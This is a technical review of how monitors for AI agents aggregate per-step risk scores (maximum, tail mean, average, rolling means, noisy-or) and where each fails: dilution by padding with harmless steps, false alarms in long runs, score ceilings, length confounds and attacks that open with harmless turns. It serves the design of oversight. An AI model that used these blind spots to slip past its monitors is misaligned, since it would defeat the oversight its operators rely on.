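In the DeepConf results, averaging the least confident 10% of windows gave the same accuracy as averaging the least confident 50%. The cutoff mattered more in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, which scores each attempt by its least probable tokens, without windows, and compares cutoffs from 5% to 40% across nine models and six benchmarks. Cutoffs between 5% and 15% best separated correct attempts from incorrect ones. Separation peaked at 10% and declined steadily beyond 15%.

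That comparison averages the absolute size of the separation, so it counts a case as a success even if incorrect attempts had the higher confidence. This happened, for example, when the model Qwen2.5-Math was tested on the SVAMP arithmetic benchmark. A monitor needs correct attempts to have the higher confidence, so the 10% peak is only a starting point for choosing k.

Window size may matter more than the fraction. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) varied the window from 4 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the fraction at 10%. As the windows grew, AUROC fell and then rose on all three benchmarks. Very short windows are sensitive to individual word choices, some of which mean little. The improbable tokens in *Filtered Reasoning Score* include "Okay" and "Alright", which several other words could have replaced equally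 well.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the DeepConf selection with a smaller model and 128 attempts per question. Keeping the 10% of attempts that scored best on their least confident windows lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.0% on grade-school arithmetic, from 94.7% to 92.7% on competition mathematics and from 81.7% to 73.3% on science and mathematics exam questions. Each set had 300 test questions, so the drops amount to four, six and 25 questions. The researchers attribute the poor results to the smaller number of attempts, since only about 13 were left to vote. Selection by the mean confidence of the final 2,048 tokens also did worse than a majority vote, so the result is better evidence about discarding attempts than about the tail mean.

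The designer of an agent monitor makes a similar choice when deciding how much activity counts as one step. Suppose the monitor averages the 400 step risks of the running example in blocks of ten and then takes the mean of the top 10% of the 40 blocks. Without noise, the score is still 0.14. With σ = 0.1, the separation falls from 3.5 standard deviations to about 3 if both critical steps are in the same block, and to about 2 if they are in different blocks, because each spike is averaged with low-risk steps before the monitor selects the top blocks. Averaging in blocks helps when the risk lasts longer. If ten consecutive steps that fill one block each score just 1σ above the background, it raises the separation from about 0.6 to 1.5.

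## The maximum step risk: sensitivity and false alarms

The maximum avoids dilution, so an agent can't lower the score by adding harmless steps. In the running example, the two critical steps each have a risk of 0.90, so the failing run scores 0.90 whether it has 40 steps or 400. The maximum also never falls as a run continues, so a monitor that checks after every step flags the same runs as one that checks only at the end. A reviewer can start reading at the step that set off the alarm.

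An alarm on the maximum goes off whenever any step's risk exceeds the threshold, so it suits rules that an agent must never break. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of rules against leaking secrets and running unapproved code. It recommends reporting how often a run contains any violation, since a system can look safe on average and still produce rare catastrophic runs.

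### False alarms in longer runs

Suppose each ordinary step exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. A harmless run escapes a false alarm only if all N steps stay below the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 this gives

40 steps: 1 − 0.999^40 = 3.9%

400 steps: 1 − 0.999^400 = 33%

4,000 steps: 1 − 0.999^4,000 = 98%

To keep the false alarm rate at 2%, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one ordinary step in 2,000 if runs have 40 steps, one in 20,000 if they have 400, and one in 200,000 if they have 4,000. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps would flag about a third of harmless 40-step runs.

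Combining several signals at each step makes false alarms even more likely. When the agent calls a tool, for example, TRACER takes the highest of three signals as the step risk. If each signal independently had a 0.001 probability of exceeding the threshold, a harmless run of 400 such steps would have 1,200 chances to cause a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would be 70%.

### When false alarms cluster

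Real step scores depend on each other, which usually means fewer flagged runs than the formula predicts. Whatever the dependence, the false-alarm rate is between p and Np. It equals p if the steps in a run always cross the threshold together, and Np if no run contains more than one crossing. For 400 steps and p = 0.001, these limits are 0.1% and 40%. The 33% for independent steps is close to the upper limit.

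Suppose false crossings come in bursts that average ten steps, perhaps because the agent is working through a file that confuses the judge. A 400-step run then averages 0.04 bursts instead of 0.4 separate crossings, and the false-alarm rate is about 3.9%, the same as for a run of 40 independent steps.

False alarms can also cluster in particular kinds of work. Most false positives in *TRACE* (2026), a different system from TRACER, came from flagging security-related words such as "disarm" and "webshell" as violations. A judge with this weakness would probably repeat the mistake within a run. Suppose 1% of harmless runs are legitimate security work in which each step crosses the threshold with probability 0.1, and no other harmless run ever crosses it. The average p is still 0.001, but the false-alarm rate is about 1% at both 40 and 400 steps. However, the monitor flags nearly every run by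 the people doing security work.

### How the highest harmless score grows

The threshold has to rise with run length because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. For independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is 2.16σ above the mean for 40 steps, 2.97σ for 400 and 3.62σ for 4,000. This gap grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), where N is the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in length adds a little less than the one before.

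The table applies this to the running example's background of 0.10 with σ = 0.1. The last column is for a failing run with one weaker critical step, whose expected risk is 0.50.

| Steps | Expected maximum of harmless run | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 77% |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 55% |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 35% |

The original critical steps, at 0.90, are far above all three thresholds, so the monitor catches them almost every time. But it needs a different threshold for each run length, because the 40-step threshold would flag 18% of harmless 400-step runs and 87% of harmless 4,000-step runs.

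Mild correlation between steps harms the maximum much less than it harms the average. With a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of steps, the expected maximum of a 400-step run falls from 2.97σ to 2.89σ above the mean, and the standard deviation of the maximum rises only from 0.38σ to 0.43σ.

These results assume that high scores become rare as quickly as they do under a normal distribution. Surprisal, for example, has no upper limit and may not meet this assumption. Suppose ordinary steps have the same mean and standard deviation, both 0.10, but follow an exponential distribution. The threshold for 2% false alarms is then 0.76 at 40 steps and 0.99 at 400, so critical steps scoring 0.90 no longer set off the alarm in the longer run. A designer therefore can't tell from the average and spread of harmless scores alone whether the maximum will work on long runs, and needs to examine the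 highest few scores out of many thousands.

### Scores with a ceiling

Judge scores usually have an upper limit, such as 1 or 100, and this causes a problem that no threshold can fix. Suppose every failed run contains at least one step with the highest possible score, and an ordinary step gets that score by mistake with probability 0.005. The share of harmless runs that also reach the top is

40 steps: 1 − 0.995^40 = 18%

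400 steps: 1 − 0.995^400 = 87%

Those harmless runs tie with the failed ones. Since a tie counts as half in AUROC, the maximum has an AUROC of 0.91 on 40-step runs but only 0.57 on 400-step runs. At 4,000 steps, nearly every harmless run reaches the top score, and AUROC is 0.50. The monitor must flag either all the tied runs or none. The tail mean can still separate the failed runs from the harmless ones if the failed runs contain more high-scoring steps.

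Coarse scales cause ties below the ceiling too. Suppose a judge uses only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and gives an ordinary step a 1 with probability 0.0001 and a 0.75 with probability 0.002. In 400-step runs, an alarm at 1 has a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, while an alarm at 0.75 or above has a rate of 57%. No threshold gives a rate in between, and a company that can review only 2% of harmless runs would have to choose at random among those tied at 1. The same happens on a scale from 0 to 100 if the judge nearly always answers in round numbers.

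A score computed from the judge's token probabilities avoids most of these ties. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* includes one such score, the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its run succeeded. The paper computes it once for a whole run, but a monitor could compute a similar score for each step.

### One wrong score

If the judge overrates the top step by e, the maximum rises by e, the tail mean by e/K and the plain average by e/N. Suppose the judge wrongly gives one step of a harmless 400-step run a risk of 0.90. With k = 0.1, the scores change as follows:

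maximum: 0.10 to 0.90

tail mean: 0.10 to 0.12

average: 0.10 to 0.102

By the maximum, this run looks exactly like the failing one.

Underrating a critical step matters less when the failure has several of them. If the judge misses one of the two in the running example, the other still gives a maximum of 0.90. If the judge has a 70% chance of detecting each critical step, independently, it has a 91% chance of detecting at least one of the two, compared with 70% when a failure has only one critical step.

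Tayebati and colleagues describe their mixed score as robust because it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no step risk changes by more than e, the trajectory score changes by no more than e. The maximum alone and the plain average also have this property. It limits the error in the trajectory score when every step score is slightly off, but it doesn't protect against one step score that is badly off, because the bound allows that entire error to reach the trajectory score.

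A monitor can guard against random errors by having the judge rescore any step above the threshold before raising the alarm. This takes little compute, since few steps cross the threshold. Rescoring won't help with systematic errors, because a judge that mistakes the word "webshell" for an attack will probably do so again.

### The hard maximum in Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms on the prompts to Gemini described earlier. Their attention probe learns to weight tokens with a softmax, which exponentiates each token's relevance score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The probe computes several such weighted averages, called heads, in parallel and adds them up.

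The paper's attention probe, trained on shorter prompts, flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. These results contradict the paper's claim that softmax weighting triggers too often on long inputs.

The researchers then replaced the weighted average in each head with the highest value of any token, a design they call MultiMax. They also tested an intermediate design that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

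| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Maximum, also used in training | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, added after softmax training | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum with 20 heads, also used in training | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest windowed average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

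The hard maximum almost eliminated missed attacks, but false alarms rose sharply with length in all three versions. Adding the maximum after softmax training did more harm than training with it. This is probably because a token with a high value but a tiny weight hardly affects a softmax average, so training does little to lower that value. The maximum doesn't use the weights, so that token's high value can then determine the score.

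With 20 heads, the probe adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise with length. If the heads' noise is independent, doubling the number of heads doubles the total's rise but multiplies its spread by only √2. This may partly explain the 82.14%, but the exact figure is unreliable because results for the hard-maximum probes varied widely between training runs.

The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, and the hard-maximum probes missed almost no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many false alarms without missing many more attacks. The long harmless prompts also differed from the short ones in content as well as length, because they were short coding requests padded with code from public repositories.

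The moving-average probe mentioned earlier gives a rough check on the formula for independent steps. It flagged 1.01% of short harmless prompts and 13.55% of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Even if the short prompts had 10,000 tokens each, the formula would give a false alarm rate of about 60% for the long ones. The gap suggests that false alarms clustered in certain prompts, or that ordinary code contains fewer suspicious tokens than the requests do.

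### Predicting failure from length alone

Because the maximum rises with length, it can appear to predict failure when it detects nothing at all. Take a failed run of N_f steps and a successful run of N_s steps, and suppose every score in both is noise from the same distribution, with no ties. The highest of the N_f + N_s scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the failed run has the higher maximum with probability

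N_f / (N_f + N_s)

This is also the AUROC if all failed runs have N_f steps and all successful runs have N_s. It is 0.50 when the lengths are equal, 0.67 when failed runs are twice as long, and 0.91 when they are ten times as long.

A length-only baseline, which uses the number of steps as the trajectory score, tests whether the maximum only reflects run length. If the maximum doesn't have a higher AUROC than this baseline on the same runs, there is no evidence that its step scores contribute anything. A further check is to compare only failed and successful runs of similar length, because length can't distinguish them.

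A baseline that uses only run length can be hard to beat. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and its failed runs were 2.4 times as long as its successful ones. At that ratio, the maximum of purely random step scores would have an AUROC of about 0.71. A model that used only the number of steps and output tokens reached 0.794, and the token count alone reached 0.802. The full monitor, which combined eight signals, reached 0.828, but its lead over the token count was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). Token log-probabilities, from which surprisal is computed, gave no signal beyond length.

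One of the eight signals was the largest surprise in a run, where surprise means how far the next screen differed from what a model trained on successful runs predicted. Adding it to the other seven, which already included length, raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.828 (p = 0.043). This is some evidence that a maximum can add information beyond length. But when the researchers repeated the signal selection and all the training inside each fold of the cross-validation, the monitor's AUROC was 0.802, no better than the token count.

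Run length is less useful while a run is still going, because a step-count alarm can't separate failing runs from successful ones until most successful runs have ended. Kumar and colleagues compared their monitor, which accumulates risk during a run instead of taking a maximum, with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 41% of failures and the step-count alarm caught 34%. With a 20% limit, the figures were 56% and 47%.

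If a test set isn't matched for length, length alone can be a perfect predictor. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* examines CoSafe, a collection in which every conversation with gradually accumulating risk has three user turns and every other conversation has one. Counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0, and taking the maximum of purely random per-turn scores would give 0.75. The paper's main tests use a benchmark built for them, in which every conversation has eight user turns.

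In their results tables, Tayebati and colleagues compare TRACER with four other measures of uncertainty, but not with the number of steps alone. If failed runs in their tests were twice as long as successful ones, the maximum of random step scores would reach an AUROC of 0.67, about the same as the lowest of TRACER's nine, 0.673. The published comparison therefore can't rule out that length contributes to TRACER's results. TRACER probably doesn't measure only length, though, because its score also includes the tail mean, which hardly grows with length.

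Differences in run length can also push the AUROC below 0.5. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, the rule that corresponds to the maximum had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the telecoms tasks, where successful runs tended to look more suspicious than failed ones. Pure noise would give 0.24 if successful runs were about three times as long as failed ones, as might happen if the agent gave up early on tasks it couldn't solve. The low value may also be partly due to chance, since only about a dozen telecoms runs succeeded. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the value of a related baseline, based only on position in the run, reversed between tasks. A length-only result from one set of tasks therefore can't replace a test on another.

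## Which failure patterns each rule detects best

The best rule for detecting a failure depends on how many steps the failure affects, how far it raises their scores, and whether those steps are adjacent.

### Scattered spikes

Statisticians call this pattern a sparse signal: a few of many noisy measurements have a raised mean, and nobody knows which ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, use a model that carries over to agent runs. Each ordinary step has a score that varies normally around the background with standard deviation σ. In a failing run, m of the N steps have scores centred hσ higher. The model ties m and h to the length of the run:

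m = N^(1 − β)

h = √(2a ln N)

Here β measures how rare the critical steps are, and a measures how strong they are. When a is 1, a typical critical step scores about as high as the highest ordinary step in a long run. The maximum easily detects failures with a above 1, so the difficult cases are those where a is below 1.

The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how strong the critical steps must be for any rule to detect them. In Donoho and Jin's notation, this detection boundary is

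a = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

a = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

For large enough N, the best possible rule makes almost no errors above the boundary, while no rule does better than chance below it. The best possible rule is a likelihood ratio, which requires knowing m and h in advance.

The maximum can be used without that knowledge, but its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range. The maximum is therefore optimal when β is at least 3/4, which means no more than about N^(1/4) critical steps. Between N^(1/4) and √N critical steps, it misses some failures that a better rule would detect. Beyond √N, a sum or average can detect much weaker signals than the maximum can. For a run of 400 steps, N^(1/4) is 4.5 and √N is 20. In theory, then, the maximum is the better choice for up to about 4 critical steps, an intermediate rule for about 4 to 20, and the sum or average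 for more than 20.

Donoho and Jin's intermediate rule is called higher criticism, a name they took from the statistician John Tukey. He told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cutoffs and keeps the largest standardised surplus. Suppose 5% of ordinary steps score above some cutoff. A harmless 400-step run should have about 20 such steps, so if a run has 34, the surplus is

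(34 − 20) / √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.2 standard deviations

A monitor could estimate the expected shares from past harmless runs. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism reaches the detection boundary for every β between 1/2 and 1, even when the number and height of the spikes are unknown.

### The same spikes in a 400-step run

The theory describes what happens as N grows without limit, so the table covers the regimes at a realistic length of 400 steps. It gives the approximate share of failing runs that each rule catches when every critical step is 2σ above the background, assuming normal, independent noise and a 2% false-alarm rate for each rule.

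| Critical steps | Maximum | Tail mean, top 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 27% | 48% | 15% |
| 20 | 46% | 93% | 48% |
| 40 | 70% | over 99% | 97% |

The tail mean overtakes the maximum somewhere between 4 and 10 critical steps, and the average overtakes the maximum at about 20, much as the theory predicts. But the tail mean still beats the average at 20 and 40 critical steps, because spikes of 2σ stand out from most ordinary steps. The average does best when the rise is both widespread and small. If 100 of the 400 steps are only 0.5σ above the background, the average detects 67% of failing runs, the tail mean 38% and the maximum 5%.

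All three rules are nearly useless when a run has only two critical steps of this height. When the spikes are four times as high, as in the running example, the maximum almost always detects them. The choice of rule therefore matters most between these two cases, when the step scores are mediocre.

### When the spikes differ in height

Donoho and Jin's model gives every critical step the same expected score, which is unlikely in a real run because some mistakes look much worse to a judge than others. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, let the expected scores vary and reach a different conclusion. If very large expected scores are at least as common as under a normal distribution, the maximum is optimal whenever the number of critical steps is below √N. Their proof also requires the distribution of expected scores to keep a regular shape as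 N grows.

Variation in spike height helps the maximum because it makes at least one very high critical step more likely, and the maximum needs only one. If the heights of the ten critical steps in the table are instead drawn from an exponential distribution with the same average of 2σ, the maximum catches about 83% of failing runs instead of 27%. The tail mean also improves, but only to about two thirds. For 400-step runs with 4 to 20 critical steps, the better rule therefore depends on how much the spikes vary, which a designer would have to check on labelled failures.

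Li and Fithian also defend the maximum on practical grounds. Even slight correlation between measurements can make higher criticism produce far more false alarms than intended, while a sufficiently cautious threshold for the maximum controls the false alarm rate under any dependence.

One recommended hybrid test raises the alarm if either the maximum or the sum of squared scores is unusually large, with half of the permitted false alarms allotted to each criterion. In simulations with 50,000 measurements and exponentially distributed heights, the hybrid matched or beat higher criticism at every level of sparsity. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (2010) similarly combines higher criticism with tests suited to widespread signals for regression problems.

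A monitor could combine the maximum and the plain average in the same way. For 20 critical steps at 2σ, an alarm on either one catches about 57% of failing runs, compared with 46% and 48% for the two rules alone. For two critical steps, it catches between 6% and 7%, slightly less than the maximum's 8%. These results are for a pair of alarms, so they don't show that a weighted sum of the two scores would work as well.

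### How far the theory applies to agents

These results assume independent scores with a known noise distribution. Agent monitors usually have neither, but some of the conclusions also hold when the noise isn't normal. For example, *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds that the maximum also reaches the boundary for count data when β is above 3/4. A monitor that counts tool errors at each step would produce such data.

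The required sample sizes can also be enormous. Donoho and Jin calculate the expected surplus used in higher criticism for 1,000 spikes of about 1.2σ among a million measurements. The theory puts these spikes in the detectable region, but the expected surplus is only 1.64 standard deviations, while pure noise typically produces a largest surplus of about 2.29. With ten billion measurements and proportionate settings, the expected surplus rises to 2.29, still below the 2.50 typical of noise. For a run of 400 steps, the regimes are a rough guide to which rule to try first, and the exact limits of 4 and 20 deserve little weight.

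### Bad steps in a row

Rules that ignore the order of the steps waste information when bad steps are adjacent, as in a loop. The maximum of rolling means uses that information. It averages every run of L consecutive steps and keeps the highest average:

max over i of (r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+L−1)) / L

Suppose ten consecutive steps of a 400-step run have an expected risk of 0.30, the background is 0.10 and σ is 0.1. These are the ten critical steps at 2σ from the table, now side by side. Without noise, the scores are

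average: 0.105

tail mean, top 10%: 0.15

maximum: 0.30

maximum of rolling means, L = 10: 0.30

The maximum and the rolling rule give the same score, but the rolling rule has much less noise. An average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the bad stretch is 6.3 standard deviations above the background instead of 2. Across the 391 overlapping windows, a threshold of 0.223 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 2%. The rolling rule then catches over 99% of failing runs, while the maximum, the tail mean and the average still catch 27%, 48% and 15%.

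If the ten spikes are scattered so that no window contains more than one, the rolling rule catches at most 7%, because each spike shares its window with nine ordinary steps.

The window should be about as long as the bad stretch. If the stretch has B steps, each hσ above the background, a window of L steps gives a separation of h√L standard deviations when it fits inside the stretch and hB/√L when it is longer than the stretch. In the example, a 40-step window halves the separation from 6.3 to 3.2. A designer who doesn't know how long failures last could try several window lengths at once, but each one adds more chances for false alarms.

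Correlated noise is a bigger problem for this rule than for the single-step maximum, because a burst of false scores looks just like a bad stretch. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the scores in a window reduces the separation from 6.3 to 3.3.

The rolling rule has had mixed results in experiments. In the Gemini tests described earlier, it raised far fewer false alarms on long prompts than the hard maximum but missed more attacks. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found it less useful. They trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic conversations for training and six outside datasets for testing.

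McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining information across tokens. Learned weights, weights based on the token scores and the plain mean did best, with only small differences between them. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close only on a dataset of medical dialogues. They suggest that specific words revealed the stakes in those dialogues, while the stakes in the other datasets depended on the whole conversation.

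That explanation fits the theory, because an average works better when the information is spread through a text. The conversations were also no longer than about 4,000 tokens, which limits dilution. The study therefore provides little evidence about long agent runs with brief failures. In an informal test of their learned-weight classifier, the researchers found that putting a harmful request after an ordinary travel question could lower its score, as one would expect if dilution affected short conversations too.

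### Many small risks that add up

If every step of a run has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the run rises from 1% after one step to 95% after 300. But the average, the rolling mean, the tail mean and the maximum all stay at 0.01, because none of them can exceed the highest step risk.

The noisy-or score introduced earlier, one minus the product of all the (1 − r_t), does grow with each step. For the 300-step run it is 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95. The score is always at least the maximum step risk, since each factor can only reduce the product. It is at most the sum of the risks, because the chance that at least one event happens can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Opoku and Banahene prove both bounds. They also show that the score is close to the maximum when one risk is large and the rest are near zero. When all the risks are small, it is close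 to the sum, less a correction for counting overlaps twice. Ten steps at 0.01, for example, have a sum of 0.10 and a noisy-or score of 0.096.

The problem is saturation. In the running example, a harmless 40-step run already scores 0.985 and the failing one 0.9998. At 400 steps, both scores are so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank the two runs. Adding up −ln(1 − r_t) avoids the rounding without changing the order in which noisy-or ranks runs:

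harmless run: 400 × 0.105 = 42.1

failing run: 398 × 0.105 + 2 × 2.303 = 46.5

On this scale, noisy-or is a sum that gives extra weight to risks near 1. A critical step at 0.90 counts 22 times as much as an ordinary step at 0.10, while in a plain average it counts nine times as much. With σ = 0.1 on the ordinary steps, the failing run is about 1.9 standard deviations above a harmless run of the same length, compared with 0.80 for the plain average. But a harmless run of 450 steps scores 47.4 and ranks above the failing run of 400 steps, so the monitor still needs a separate threshold for each length.

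*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) addresses saturation in a related problem, combining the estimated risks of an agent's skill files (text instructions for particular tasks) into one score. Because noisy-or approaches 1 as the number of skills grows, the paper proposes basing the score on a geometric mean of the safe probabilities, with each skill weighted by how often the agent uses it. This prevents saturation, but the score no longer accumulates risk across skills, so 300 equally used skills with a risk of 0.01 each still give 0.01. A rarely used, high-risk skill also has little effect on the score. If one use in 400 involves a skill with a risk of 0.90 and the rest have a risk of 0.01, the score is only 0.016. The paper presents the formula as an initial heuristic and doesn't test it.

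The experiments by Opoku and Banahene show that scoring retrieval and tool use as well as the final answer catches failures that aren't visible in the final answer. They don't show whether noisy-or is the right formula either, because they don't compare it with the maximum or the average. The first simulation has only three possible failure points per run, and three steps at 0.10 give a noisy-or score of 0.27, so saturation would hardly matter there.

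Opoku and Banahene also describe an alarm that accumulates only the risk above an acceptable level. A simple version with an acceptable risk of 0.10 adds 0.8 × (r_t − 0.10) − 0.08 to a running total at each step, and sounds when the total reaches 3.9. If the expected risk of each step in a harmless run is at most 0.10, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2%, however long the run is. From the start of a run, 49 steps at 0.30 trigger the alarm, while a single step at 0.90 adds only 0.56 to the total.

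The guarantee makes late failures slower to detect. Each ordinary step at 0.10 subtracts 0.08 from the total, so after 100 of them it takes 149 steps at 0.30 to trigger the alarm. Resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, as the quality-control method CUSUM does, would catch late failures much sooner, but false alarms would then become more likely as runs get longer.

### Adding persistence to the maximum

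Corll proposes a score for conversations that starts with the maximum and adds points for persistence. Text patterns sort suspicious phrases into categories with weights from 0.2 to 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches, capped at 1. The conversation score is

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with any match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

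The category term is never negative, and the total is capped at 1. One bonus adds 0.2 when turn scores keep rising, and another adds 0.7 when the user repeats nearly the same message several times. The system blocks a conversation that scores 0.7 or more. Without the bonuses, a conversation with four turns at 0.5, all from one category, scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while one with a single turn at 0.3 among four scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41.

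Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 534 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations (1.20%). These results are good for a system that runs no language model, but several caveats apply.

Corll made nearly all of the attack conversations by combining suspicious sentences from a public collection of attack prompts, whereas most of the harmless conversations came from real users. On two other datasets, where attackers approached their goal gradually in innocent language, the system detected no attacks, and he excluded those results as outside its scope. He also labelled as harmless 60 conversations that each had one suspicious turn. This favours formulas that discount isolated spikes in risk, which an agent monitor may need to catch.

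It is also unclear whether the test data were separate from the tuning data. Corll says they were, but his comparison of persistence weights lists the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, and the same detection and false-alarm rates for the chosen weight of 0.45.

In that comparison, raising the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.400 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%. Corll calls this a phase transition, but he explains it by how the scores add up. Two of his categories have a weight of 0.3, so a conversation that matches one of them on every turn scores 0.3 plus the persistence weight, and it reaches the threshold of 0.7 when the persistence weight is 0.4. Different category weights would change the persistence weight at which detection jumps.

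The persistence term has a deeper weakness because the share of matching turns is an average. Four matching turns out of four get the same persistence score as 400 out of 400, so the score doesn't grow with the length of an attack. Harmless turns also dilute it. A conversation with four turns at 0.3 scores 0.75 and is blocked, but adding one harmless turn lowers the score to 0.66, and the conversation passes. Of Corll's 54 missed attacks, 15 fit this pattern because they opened with harmless turns.

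The formula also relies on ordinary turns scoring exactly zero. If an agent judge gave every step a nonzero score, the share of matching steps would be 100% in every run. A designer would have to choose a cutoff for a match, then test whether the persistence term improves on the maximum alone. Corll reports no such comparison on his main test set.

### Harm that appears only in combination

Some failures don't show up when each step is scored separately. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* defines a class of harmful conversations in which every turn scores below the alarm threshold on its own, but a score that includes the history exceeds its own threshold. The average, the tail mean and the maximum of the turn scores also stay below the turn-level threshold, so they miss all of these conversations. A lower threshold might catch some, but only if the individual turns score at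 least slightly worse than harmless ones. Noisy-or could exceed the turn-level threshold, but it could also do so on a long harmless conversation.

The paper addresses this by computing three new scores from the conversation so far. The first measures how far the topic has drifted from the user's opening request. The second tracks how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and rises faster as its profile of them nears completion. The third measures whether the model is refusing less often.

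A fixed weighted sum of these three signals worked poorly. On synthetic conversations of equal length, its AUROC was about 0.60 in one version of the benchmark and 0.52 in a broader one. Searching for better weights raised the AUROC in the broader version to 0.78, but the best combination put 95% of the weight on a single signal.

A small neural network that read the signals and several other features turn by turn did much better. Trained only on synthetic conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people. All of them had three user turns, so length couldn't explain the result. However, the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections and may have differed in other ways. On the same test, Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that read the whole transcript, reached 0.997, but Llama Guard 3, another classifier, reached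 only 0.695. For harm of this kind, reading the history better probably helps more than improving the formula that combines separate step scores.

### Patterns, rules and blind spots

| Pattern | Best rule | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few high spikes | Maximum | A single wrong score, especially in long runs |
| Several weak spikes of similar height | Tail mean or higher criticism | Very few spikes; correlated noise |
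| Several spikes of very different heights | Maximum | Failures in which no step stands out |
| Slightly raised risk across much of the run | Average | Brief failures in long runs |
| Bad steps in a row | Maximum of rolling means | Scattered spikes; bursts of false scores |
| Small, independent chances of harm at each step | Noisy-or, with true probabilities | Saturation in long runs |
| Repeated moderate warnings | Peak plus accumulation | Harmless turns mixed in with the warnings |
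| Steps that are harmful only in combination | A score that reads the history | Kinds of build-up that the score was not built or trained to recognise |

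## The weighted sum of tail mean and maximum, and what justifies it

A designer who doesn't know which pattern a failure will follow can combine the maximum and the tail mean. TRACER's trajectory score is a weighted sum of the maximum step risk and the top-k tail mean. Tayebati and colleagues support this score with theorems about coherence, stability and the probability of failure. The theorems are mostly correct, but simpler rules have the same properties, so the theorems don't show that a monitor should use the weighted sum. A better argument is that the weighted sum loses fairly little whether a failure has a few critical steps or dozens.

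### How TRACER scores a step

TRACER's first signal is the filtered surprisal described earlier. The other three compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

The repetition signal compares each agent step with the agent's other recent steps. For each pair, TRACER multiplies the cosine similarity by the share of distinct content words that the two texts have in common, and keeps the highest product. The product is meant to separate loops from legitimate lists, where the sentences are similar but the names in them change. But the word comparison ignores purely numeric tokens, so two lookups that differ only in a numeric order number can still look like a loop.

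The two mismatch signals, the tool gap and the reply gap, each equal 1 minus a cosine similarity. A correct call and the database record it returns may be worded quite differently, so harmless steps probably have gaps well above zero.

With weights α, β and γ, the step risk is

r_t = max(surprisal, α × repetition, β × tool gap, γ × reply gap)

The reply gap counts only on user steps, and the repetition signal and tool gap count only on agent steps. Suppose all the weights are 1 and an agent confidently repeats a lookup. The step's surprisal is 0.20, its tool gap is 0.40, and its repetition signal is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The step risk is 0.76, while an average of the three signals would be 0.45.

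The paper takes this maximum within a single step, and its comparison of "MAX" with additive and multiplicative variants also applies within a step. Neither determines how to combine the steps of a run.

Tayebati and colleagues justify the surprisal signal with a standard identity. If tokens follow a true distribution Q and the model assigns them probabilities P, the expected surprisal is the entropy of Q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

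The identity is less informative about text the agent writes itself. The paper's tests use temperature 0, at which the agent always writes its most probable token. Q then puts all its probability on that token, so the entropy is zero and all of the surprisal counts as divergence. The identity therefore can't separate unavoidable uncertainty from a fault in the model.

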